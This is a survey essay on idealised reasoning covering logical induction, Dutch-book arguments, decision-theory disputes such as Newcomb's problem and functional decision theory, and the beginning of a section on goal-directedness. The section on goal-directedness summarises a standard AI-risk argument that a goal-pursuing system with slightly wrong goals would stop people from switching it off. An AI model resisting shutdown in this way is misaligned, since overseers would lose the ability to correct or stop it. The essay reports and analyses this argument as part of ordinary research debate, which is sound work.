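- Universal inductivity (8): with enough time, the reasoner should predict sequences at least about as well as the universal semimeasure. This is an idealised predictor, due to Ray Solomonoff, that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and that no program can compute exactly.
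- Gaifman inductivity (13): as the reasoner checks more and more cases of a true claim of the form "for every x, ψ(x)", its probability for the claim should approach 1.
- Old evidence (17): a new theory should get credit for explaining facts that people already knew, as general relativity did for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

Non-dogmatism (6), which Rudolf Carnap also wanted, requires a reasoner not to be certain that a mathematical claim is true or false without a proof. Uniform non-dogmatism (7) extends this to whole theories. For example, a reasoner should assign a probability above 0 to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, being true together, even though there are infinitely many of them.

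The remaining three desiderata concern how the reasoner handles questions about itself and about impossibilities. It should know what it knows (10, introspection). It should expect its future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones (11, self-trust). It should also give sensible answers to questions about what would follow from a falsehood (16). In 1993, a mathematician would have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, a strange kind of elliptic curve would exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the strictly logical answer has been that everything would follow, including 1 = 2, which is much less useful.

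These desiderata have different kinds of support. The intended use justifies efficiency and attention to decisions, and resistance to Dutch books matters because a reasoner without it can be exploited. Most of the others rest on intuition. Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure about introspection, because a reasoner may know some things only implicitly and it isn't clear how many times it should have to know that it knows that 1 = 1.

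### Why no reasoner can meet them all

Two sets of these desiderata are inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no reasoner can satisfy computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity together. They also cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that computability, non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity conflict even if we require only a very weak form of coherence.

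Kurt Gödel showed that some true claims of the form "for every x, ψ(x)" have no proof. Gaifman inductivity requires the reasoner to approach certainty about these claims, while non-dogmatism forbids it. A computable reasoner can't satisfy both even if non-dogmatism is relaxed to forbid only becoming certain that a true claim is false.

Write Pₙ(G) for the reasoner's probability for a claim G on day n. Because a program computes these probabilities, arithmetic can describe them, and a standard technique from Gödel's work lets us construct a claim G that is equivalent to this:

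For every k, there is a day n after day k on which Pₙ(G) < 1/k.

In other words, G is true if and only if its own probability keeps dropping as close to 0 as we like.

Suppose the probability of G settles at 0.2. From some day onwards it stays above 0.1, so we can choose a k of at least 10 such that Pₙ(G) ≥ 1/k on every day after day k. This claim is true, and the reasoner can check it for each day by calculation, so by Gaifman inductivity the reasoner becomes certain of it. But the claim contradicts G, so even weak coherence requires the probability of G to be 0, not 0.2. The same argument rules out every other positive value.

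The probability of G must therefore settle at 0. But then it drops below 1/k for every k, which makes G true, so the reasoner ends up certain that a true claim is false.

A similar argument produces the conflict that doesn't involve non-dogmatism. G is a claim about every k, and for each k the reasoner can find a suitable day by searching. If Gaifman inductivity also covers claims whose cases need a search to confirm, the reasoner has to become certain of G, but coherence still forces the probability of G down to 0.

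No method can satisfy every desideratum on the list. Hutter and colleagues, who advocated Gaifman inductivity, ended up with probabilities that no program can approximate. Garrabrant and colleagues give up Gaifman inductivity and keep computability, coherence and non-dogmatism. That choice makes sense if the purpose is to understand reasoning that a machine could carry out, but the proof alone doesn't show which desideratum to give up.

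### Prices, traders and exploitation

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books, such as the robot's losing bets on the kitchen, to defend the laws of probability. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that de Finetti's bookie can win just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Anyone who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can take money from someone who gives each possible digit a 10% chance. Only a reasoner that knows all of mathematics is safe, so Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by limiting how much the bookie can compute.

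Their definition has five parts.

1. A deductive process, such as a theorem-proving program, publishes a growing list of proved claims. Dₙ is the list on day n.
2. Each day the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every claim φ. The price is its probability for φ, and also the price in dollars at which it will buy or sell a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.
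3. A trader is a program that produces a strategy for buying and selling each day. It may spend longer on this every day, but the time it takes on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. This is called polynomial time. The size of its orders must also vary continuously with the prices.
4. A "world" assigns true or false to every claim. On day n we value the trader's cash and shares in each world that respects the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true.
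5. The trader exploits the prices if these values, over all days and all the worlds that remain on each day, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them. A reasoner with such prices is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the reasoner prices Goldbach's conjecture at 0.30 and its negation at 0.50. A trader buys one share of each for 80 cents. In every world exactly one of the two shares is worth $1, so the trader is certain to gain 20 cents, without using any facts about prime numbers. If it can repeat the trade every day, it gains $20 in 100 days, and its gains have no limit if the prices never change. A logical inductor must therefore correct these prices eventually, but there is no deadline, because a trader that makes 20 cents a day for a finite number of days gains only a finite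 amount.

Other traders have to risk money before they can profit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process outputs the proof on day 10, then on day 9 the trader's nine shares are still worthless in at least one remaining world, where it has lost $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every remaining world. After 100 days, the trader owns shares worth $100 that cost it $50. It exploits the prices because its gains keep growing while it never risked more than $4.50.

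A trader can even profit from claims that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5, and the deductive process then proves "φ or ψ". At least one set of shares pays $10 in every remaining world, so the holding is worth at least that much, even if nobody ever finds out which claim is true.

### An algorithm that meets the criterion

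It isn't obvious that anything can meet this criterion, because there are infinitely many traders to guard against, and the prices and the traders' actions depend on each other. Consider a claim χ that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents, χ is true and traders should buy it, while at 60 cents, χ is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no stable price. The definition therefore requires traders' orders to change continuously with price, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

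The algorithm first combines the traders into one. It adds one polynomial-time trader to the pool each day, going through all of them in order. For each trader k and each budget of b dollars, it makes a copy of the trader and scales down the copy's orders so that the copy can never lose more than b dollars. The combined trader consists of all these copies, each with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Because the weights shrink quickly, the combined trader can never lose more than $2, even though the budgets have no upper limit.

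The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars from its trades on day n, whatever the world is like. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues adjust each price by adding the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. For instance, if a trader orders 0.6 − p shares at price p, the unchanged price is 0.60, where it orders nothing. At unchanged prices, the combined trader can only buy shares that cost $1 or sell shares that cost nothing, and it can't profit from either. The algorithm doesn't need to find these prices exactly, so it tries lists of fractions until one is close enough.

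The combined trader therefore gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, over all days. If some trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader's gains would have no limit either, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position and its other copies can't lose more than $2. But it never gains more than $1, so no trader can exploit the prices.

### How the other desiderata follow

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two desiderata, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and the logical induction criterion is their formal version of the latter. They prove that formal versions of desiderata 2 to 11 follow. Most of the proofs show that a trader could make money from a reasoner that lacked the property in question.

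For example, if the price of a claim kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents every time. Every claim's price must therefore settle down. If the prices of "φ", "ψ" and "φ or ψ" settled at values that broke the laws of probability, a trader could buy whichever side was too cheap and sell the other, so the prices must be coherent in the limit.

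The most striking results concern claims that are quick to write down but slow to prove. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far longer on each larger input, and let φₙ be the claim that its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. A trader can buy φₙ whenever its price on day n is below, say, 95 cents, collect $1 when the proof arrives, and start again. To stop the trader from profiting this way forever, the prices Pₙ(φₙ) must approach 1, even if each proof arrives centuries after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

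If very distant digits of π are hard to predict, the prices for "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, because a trader who could keep buying at 8 cents would gain 2 cents a share on average. For a claim that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents, so closely that no trader can predict which side they will fall on. Claims like this one cause contradictions in a formal logic that can define truth for its own sentences, but the logical inductor assigns this claim a probability close to 80%.

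The proof of non-dogmatism works differently. Suppose nobody can disprove φ, but its price sinks towards 0. A trader buys one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5 and so on, spending no more than $1 in total. Because φ can't be disproved, it is always true in at least one remaining world, where every share is worth $1. The value of the trader's holdings therefore has no upper limit, so the trader meets the definition of exploiting the prices.

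But this trader may never receive any money, because φ might be false even if no one can ever prove it. The reasoner has offered an unlimited prize, for a limited stake, on a possibility that it can't rule out. With a Dutch book, it would face a guaranteed loss, which it doesn't here. Perhaps a good reasoner shouldn't make such an offer, but that claim needs a further intuition, so the criterion's similarity to Dutch book arguments doesn't fully justify it.

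### The desiderata it fails

Logical inductors can't satisfy Gaifman inductivity, because they satisfy the desiderata that conflict with it. For example, a logical inductor learns to expect that no particular computation will find a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. But Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove that no such proof exists, so a logical inductor that learns only from Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of this, however many cases it checks.

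The algorithm also fails on efficiency and on attention to decisions. It can't select which claims to work on, so someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it to the relevant claims.

It is unclear whether logical inductors satisfy the other two. Before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, a logical inductor would have had to allow that it might be false, and would probably have had sensible beliefs about what would follow if it were. Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees this, because the probability that Fermat's last theorem is false ends up at 0, and the conditional probabilities may then be unreasonable. As for old evidence, a logical inductor does keep finding new patterns in old data, but it does so by trying every polynomial-time method in turn, which doesn't explain how a scientist comes up with a good theory.

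### How strongly the results support the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logical claims. They point out that people defend Bayesian probability similarly, by showing that many good properties follow from one requirement, that nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner.

This argument has some merit. The logical induction criterion is short and doesn't mention calibration, digits of π or self-trust, yet it implies desiderata 2 to 11, most of which other people had proposed decades earlier for their own reasons. That is some evidence that these properties have a common source. A definition of a good reasoner that just listed the ten desiderata would also imply them, but trivially, so it would be less informative.

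Still, the ten results are not independent pieces of evidence. The criterion protects against every pattern that a polynomial-time trader can profit from, and failures of coherence, calibration and statistical learning are all patterns of that kind. It therefore isn't very surprising that each of these properties holds. The results on self-trust and self-reference are stronger evidence, since earlier work on those topics had often run into paradoxes.

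The score also depends on who writes the list. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shortened account, lists only the first twelve desiderata, and logical inductors satisfy all of them. The longer list from 2016 also includes three desiderata that they fail and two doubtful cases, although the criterion is the same. Even on the full list, a simple count of successes would be misleading, because the failures are among the most important items for anyone who wants to build something.

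Some of the successes are weaker than their names suggest. Suppose claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the claims in each group are all true if a certain very distant digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each claim 50%. If a group of a billion claims then turns out to be true, the reasoner's record looks terrible, although its probabilities were reasonable. The calibration theorem allows for this. Under it, if the share of true claims among those given a probability of about 80% converges, it converges to about 80%, and otherwise it only has to keep returning there. This is a sensible replacement for the original desideratum, but it doesn't guarantee a good record at every stage.

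A bigger problem is that almost all the guarantees are about what happens eventually. If someone replaced the first billion days of a logical inductor's prices with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited amount of money in a billion days. The criterion is pass-or-fail, and both versions pass. To say that the original is better, we need another standard, such as how quickly the prices become accurate.

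For any logical inductor, no program can calculate deadlines by which the prices of provable claims will come close to $1 and stay there. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable claim, a day after which its price would always be above 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. We could then determine whether any given claim has a proof by searching for one while checking whether the price had missed a deadline. If there is a proof, the search finds it. If there isn't, non-dogmatism keeps the price from approaching $1, so it eventually misses a deadline. But no program can determine in general which claims of arithmetic have proofs, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

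This argument counts against the list as much as against the criterion. It uses only the facts that the prices are computable, that they approach 1 for every theorem and that they don't approach 1 for anything else. Any reasoner that satisfies computability, coherence in the limit and strict non-dogmatism would have the same defect. Someone who wants a known deadline for every theorem has to give up one of those three desiderata, and the 2016 list doesn't include such a deadline.

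Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical. They compare it to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which nobody can run but whose basic idea of weighting many experts by their accuracy and simplicity is common in machine learning. This answers part of the objection, because the running time of one algorithm isn't a fault in the criterion. A faster algorithm might satisfy the same criterion, and a definition can clarify what good reasoning is without providing an efficient way to do it. The comparison gives less reason to expect practical benefits, because methods that combine experts have a long record of making good predictions, whereas in 2016 nobody had tested a practical version of logical induction.

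They do suggest how someone could test one. A researcher would choose a limited area of mathematics and a set of very fast traders, then use a standard approximation method to find nearly stable prices. The framework allows this because it doesn't depend on polynomial time. With only fast traders to guard against, the reasoner could run faster too, but it would learn fewer patterns and might lose some of the ten properties that made the criterion attractive.

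## Decision theory: judging theories by how well their agents do

An agent with probabilities and a utility function still needs a rule for working out what would happen if it took each action, and decision theorists disagree about that rule. All sides take the utility function as given (in most of their examples it is dollars), so the desiderata apply to the procedure for choosing actions. The most popular desideratum is that agents who follow the procedure should end up with a lot of utility. Different ways of measuring success favour different theories, so this is not a neutral test.

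### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B. It can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and nothing if she expected it to take both.

Agents who take only B average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Agents who take both boxes average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But B is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and either way, taking both brings $1,000 more than taking only B. The agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty.

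Both arguments are based on maximising expected utility, but they use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent has taken the action, so it recommends one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would cause. If q is the probability that B is full, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

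The difference in average winnings doesn't settle which theory is better. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Suppose that 90 of 100 Scots take one box, 90 of 100 English people take both, and the predictor fills B for every Scot and nobody else. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, because most one-boxers are Scots and most two-boxers are English. Yet every one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer with both boxes, because their choice doesn't affect whether B is full.

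EDT makes a similar mistake in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An agent following standard EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't prevent the lesion or the cancer. To measure how well a decision theory does, we therefore need to know what would change if the agent chose differently, and decision theories differ on how to answer that.

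### Benson-Tilsen's list

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction, collected his requirements in *Desiderata for decision theory*. He thinks decision theory has two purposes: to direct a reasoning process to work out how to achieve particular goals, and to direct autonomous agents to achieve such goals reliably. He sorts the desiderata under four headings.

- Optimal bounded reasoning: the reasoner answers as many questions as it can, as accurately and cheaply as possible.
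- Philosophically sound reasoning: the theory removes our confusion about reasoners that have limited resources and are part of the world they reason about.
- Optimal decision-making: the agent does well in as many settings as possible.
- Philosophically sound decision-making: the theory removes our confusion about rational agents of that kind.

Theorems about the best possible reasoners and agents would solve the problems under the two "optimal" headings. We would have solved the problem of sound decision-making once we could analyse an agent's design and explain, persuasively and accurately, whether it acts for reasons we would endorse. Researchers can check a theorem's proof, but they have to judge for themselves whether an explanation is persuasive.

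The entries under these headings are more concrete. An agent should think less if thinking too hard would overheat its circuits. It should also avoid actions that crash its training process. Ordinary reinforcement learning may not teach it this, because the crash prevents the penalty from arriving. Two copies of the agent should be able to meet at one of two coffee shops without communicating.

Benson-Tilsen judges a formal version of any of these by how enlightening it is about the two purposes. He wants more than a literal match, and reflective stability, which he considers crucial, illustrates why. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no incentive to change how it forms beliefs and chooses actions. A machine that can't conceive of changing itself would probably qualify, but we would learn nothing from it about how to keep a capable agent pointed at its goals. This test is weak in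 that researchers may disagree about what is enlightening.

The list also requires the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even when both boxes are transparent, and to ignore blackmail. Causal decision theorists reject both requirements, so causal decision theory's failure to meet them counts against it only if the requirements have independent support. Benson-Tilsen presents the list as a draft of his current hypotheses and finds it plausible that people could build safe and capable AI without a deeper theory of decisions.

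### The $10 bill and the bees

Two of the desiderata conflict. Suppose an agent believes that if it picks up a $10 bill, bees will appear. Given that belief, it should leave the bill alone, so it always does, and it never finds out that no bees would appear. The belief is a spurious counterfactual, a false belief about what would happen if the agent took an action, which persists because the agent never takes it.

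An agent that acts on mathematical proofs can fall into this trap without making a logical error. Let φ be the claim "if I take the bill, bees appear", and suppose the agent leaves the bill as soon as it finds a proof of φ. In formal logic, an if-then claim is true whenever its first part is false. So if φ has a proof, the agent finds it and leaves the bill, which makes φ true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" can also prove φ. The agent therefore finds a proof and leaves the bill.

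Reinforcement learning generally avoids the problem by exploring, which means occasionally trying actions that look bad. But another desideratum is that an agent shouldn't risk a catastrophe just to gather information. An agent that tries each avoided action with a probability of 1% a day will soon pick up the bill, but if another of those actions is pressing a button that really does destroy the building, the agent has a 63% chance of pressing it within 100 days.

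An agent can't reliably calculate which experiments are worth the risk, because the calculation depends on the belief that the experiment would test. Suppose that bees are as bad as losing $1,000, and that the agent expects to see a hundred more $10 bills. If it gives the bees a probability of 50%, a trial about breaks even. If it is 99.9% sure of them, the trial has an expected gain of $1 and an expected loss of $999, so the agent won't make it. An agent that is equally sure about the bees and the button can't tell which belief is spurious without other evidence, such as a report from someone who has already picked up the bill.

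### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory, FDT, meant to do well where either CDT or EDT does badly. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Other things may depend on the same function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. When an FDT agent imagines taking one box, it also imagines that the predictor expected this, so it takes one box. The lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions, so the FDT agent smokes.

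FDT does better than both rivals in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is stranded in the desert and will die without help, which would be as bad for it as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take it to the city if she believes that it will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay. They know this beforehand, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind. If she is wrong 1% of the time about each kind of agent, those that would pay, as FDT agents would, lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and those that wouldn't lose $990,000.

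A CDT agent that knew about such a problem in advance would bind itself to pay if it could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is simpler to act as one would have bound oneself to act, and that a correct theory of rationality should endorse its own use. But they rest their case mainly on utility, which they say gives their other arguments force. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented the theory in a philosophy journal, with new counterexamples to both rivals.

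FDT doesn't fully explain its central step, in which the agent considers what would happen if a function gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. This is like considering what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 weren't 7,336. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the 2017 paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there are no good models of such suppositions. In ordinary mathematical reasoning everything follows from a falsehood, so box B would be both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap but call it technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be false. That reply covers claims whose truth nobody knows, but it helps less with a claim that the agent can refute by finishing its own calculation. Logical inductors may have the same trouble with refuted claims.

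MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which function a physical object computes. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and the reverse. It computes the same function as ours if its minus sign marks positive numbers, but a different one if the sign marks negative numbers. A predictor's brain can be reinterpreted in a similar way, so FDT's advice could depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

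He also argues that FDT would take both boxes against the predictor who goes by nationality, since she isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, and that the theory then loses much of its original motivation. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who replied in the comments, doubts that agents should take only one box in such cases. The numbers for the Scots support Demski. A theory isn't defective for taking both boxes when one-boxing wouldn't fill B.

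### Which problems count as fair

Any decision theory does badly if someone sets out to punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards only the agents that follow it. To exclude such cases, they limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Benson-Tilsen similarly asks that an agent do as well as any other policy would in problems where every agent's success depends only on its own actions. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. They report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

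The original dispute returns as a disagreement over what "depends only on" means. Schwarz notes that a causal decision theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. If "depends" refers to evidence instead, EDT will often do best. He finds no independent definition under which FDT always wins.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a difficult case of their own, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any agent that acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the action, yet the FDT agent always loses, while other agents may win. They consider this unfair to FDT and would compare its result with how a CDT agent does against a copy of itself, but they have no general method for constructing such counterpart problems.

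A reversed version of Newcomb's problem shows how much the results depend on the choice of cases. Schwarz calls it Newcomb's Revenge in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes look the same, but a demon has filled box B only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should now take both boxes. If this demon is also right 99% of the time, the average payoffs are as follows.

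| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | $11,000 | $991,000 |

An agent that faces each problem equally often does slightly better as a two-boxer, but it does better as a one-boxer if Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 50.03% of the cases.

By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the Revenge is unfair because it rewards agents for how they behave in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to treat the two problems differently, since each demon favours agents with a certain disposition. One of his readers gave a better reason, which is that people constantly decide whether to trust each other by predicting what the other will do, whereas hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so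 their choices may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem at all. This part of the disagreement is about how common certain situations are, so evidence could bear on it, though not on what "fair" means. Simulation is one way to look for such evidence. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has agents with different decision theories compete directly. But whoever builds the environment chooses which problems the agents face, and that choice affects which theory wins.

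### Before and after the prediction

A theory's score also depends on when we start counting losses. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's problems, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000. She sends the demand only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment for 0.09% of the agents that would refuse, agents that would refuse lose $900 on average, while agents that would pay lose $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after the demand arrives, when refusing costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000. If she made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, it would pay.

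Schwarz finds such advice insane, because someone who has already received the letter can't choose not to be a target and does far better by paying. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But he prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and CDT usually does best on that measure.

In MacAskill's starker version, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will certainly burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right, and she left a note explaining this. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's procedure chose Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. This violates MacAskill's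 principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each action will bring should take the action with the highest utility.

Demski replies that we should evaluate the whole policy, using the problem's probabilities from before the agent reads the note. Agents disposed to take Right almost always pay $100, while agents disposed to take Left almost always pay nothing but burn to death once in a trillion trillion cases. By that standard, Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. He compares objecting that this agent can see the bomb to complaining about a good bet because it happened to lose.

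The comparison isn't quite fair, because a gambler who has lost can no longer do anything about the bet, while the agent in front of the boxes can still take Right. Demski has a consistent standard for ranking policies in advance, and it allows for new information. MacAskill objected that, under this standard, someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since learned that they prefer hummus would choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy in advance is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. But he doesn't show why an agent that has seen the bomb should still care how its policy ranked beforehand.

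MacAskill thinks the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are theories of which act is right, while the case for FDT is mostly about which procedure an agent should run. A causal decision theorist can consistently hold that betraying a partner is the right act and that it is better to be the sort of person who wouldn't. Which procedure to run matters more to someone designing an AI system, but MacAskill expects the answer to be messy and to depend on the agent's environment and computing power. Schwarz suggests that the designer could also build a CDT agent that cares about others and is too proud to give in to blackmail. This leaves the decision procedure alone and changes the utility function, which the rest of the debate holds fixed.

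Demski concedes that the 2017 paper "dropped the ball" by not defining fairness in at least a simple setting. He suggests single-player games in which a tree specifies every chance event and everything the agent can observe. Unfair problems can't arise there because the tree can't represent how an agent reaches its choice, and the best policy to choose in advance is well defined. But this setting leaves out uncertainty about logic, which was the hard part FDT was meant to address.

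### Bounded inductive rationality

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) later proposed a criterion that does not depend on what an untaken action would have brought. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round t it chooses one of the available options, announces an estimate eₜ of that option's reward, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The rewards of the other options stay undefined.

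The agent also has a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward hₜ. The criterion has two parts.

1. No overestimation: the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far must approach 0 or stay below it in the long run.
2. Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to follow the hypothesis's advice in some test rounds, and the hypothesis's record, the sum of rₜ − hₜ over those tests, must fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

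Suppose that one option always gives a reward of 0.6 and the other gives a reward equal to a very distant binary digit of π, a different one each round. We assume the agent can't predict these digits better than by guessing. The reward always matches the promise of the hypothesis "take the sure option, promise 0.6", so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.6. Because the agent can't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also reach 0.6. The digits average only 0.5, so it has to take the sure option in nearly every round. If the sure option gave 0.4, hypotheses that recommend the digit and promise 0.49, 0.499 and so on would lead the agent to choose the digits in the same way.

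Now suppose that one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew its own choice in advance, and always took the better option given that knowledge, would contradict itself. The criterion causes no contradiction, because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the first.

Similarly, the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem because large rewards follow that choice. A causal decision theorist will object that the criterion assumes the answer by ignoring the extra $1,000 left behind each time. Researchers who study repeated choices often count such losses by measuring regret, which compares the agent's rewards with those that other choices would have given. But in the example with the 0.5 option, whichever option the agent takes, the other would have given 0.5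 more, so an agent can keep its regret low only by choosing at random in a way that the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require randomising. That is a good reason not to demand low regret everywhere, but it doesn't show that the $1,000 is irrelevant.

Computers can meet the criterion by auctioning each decision among the hypotheses. A hypothesis can bid no more than its wealth, and the highest bidder makes the decision, pays the reward it promised and keeps the reward that results. Hypothesis number i also receives an allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so even one with little wealth can eventually afford another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards 0, so overestimation does too. The resulting agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses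 on its list.

Such an agent wouldn't believe in the bees forever. Eventually, a hypothesis that recommends picking up the bill and promises a decent reward would win an auction, and the agent would get the promised reward. The same rule makes the agent press the dangerous button repeatedly if a hypothesis keeps promising a high reward for it, because the agent can reject the hypothesis only if its record keeps falling. In this setting, the worst mistake loses one round's reward, and another round always follows. The theorems therefore rule out by assumption the catastrophes that Benson-Tilsen's other desideratum is about.

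The criterion allows many different outcomes in games between two such agents. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, they can learn to cooperate, although each cares only about the current round. But agents that nearly always betray each other can also satisfy the criterion. As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the limit.

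## Goal-directedness: judging a definition against intuitions

The decision theories in the previous section assume that an agent has a goal, without specifying what having one requires. The topic page *Goal-Directedness* on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate on this question, describes goal-directedness as the property of aiming at some goal and adds that the idea needs formalising. Researchers judge a proposed definition mainly by whether its results match their intuitions.

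### Why the definition matters

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) examines a common argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. According to this argument, a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, so if those goals are even slightly wrong, it will end up working against us. For example, it will stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. The argument doesn't apply to systems that don't pursue goals, so building such systems might avoid the danger.

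We can't define goal-directed systems as those that maximise a utility function, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a stone lying in a field maximises the function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it lies there and 0 to every other history.

Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to any sensible opponent. Saying that the first program is trying to win lets us predict how it will play under the new rules.

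But people also talk about goals when they don't understand something, as when they explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods. If "it pursues a goal" only means that we have no better model of a system, we can't conclude that the system will seek power. The argument about AI risk needs the stronger claim that the goal accurately predicts what the system will do in new situations.

### Five tests from earlier writing

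In January 2021, Adam Shimi and his collaborators published a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness, and drew five tests from it.
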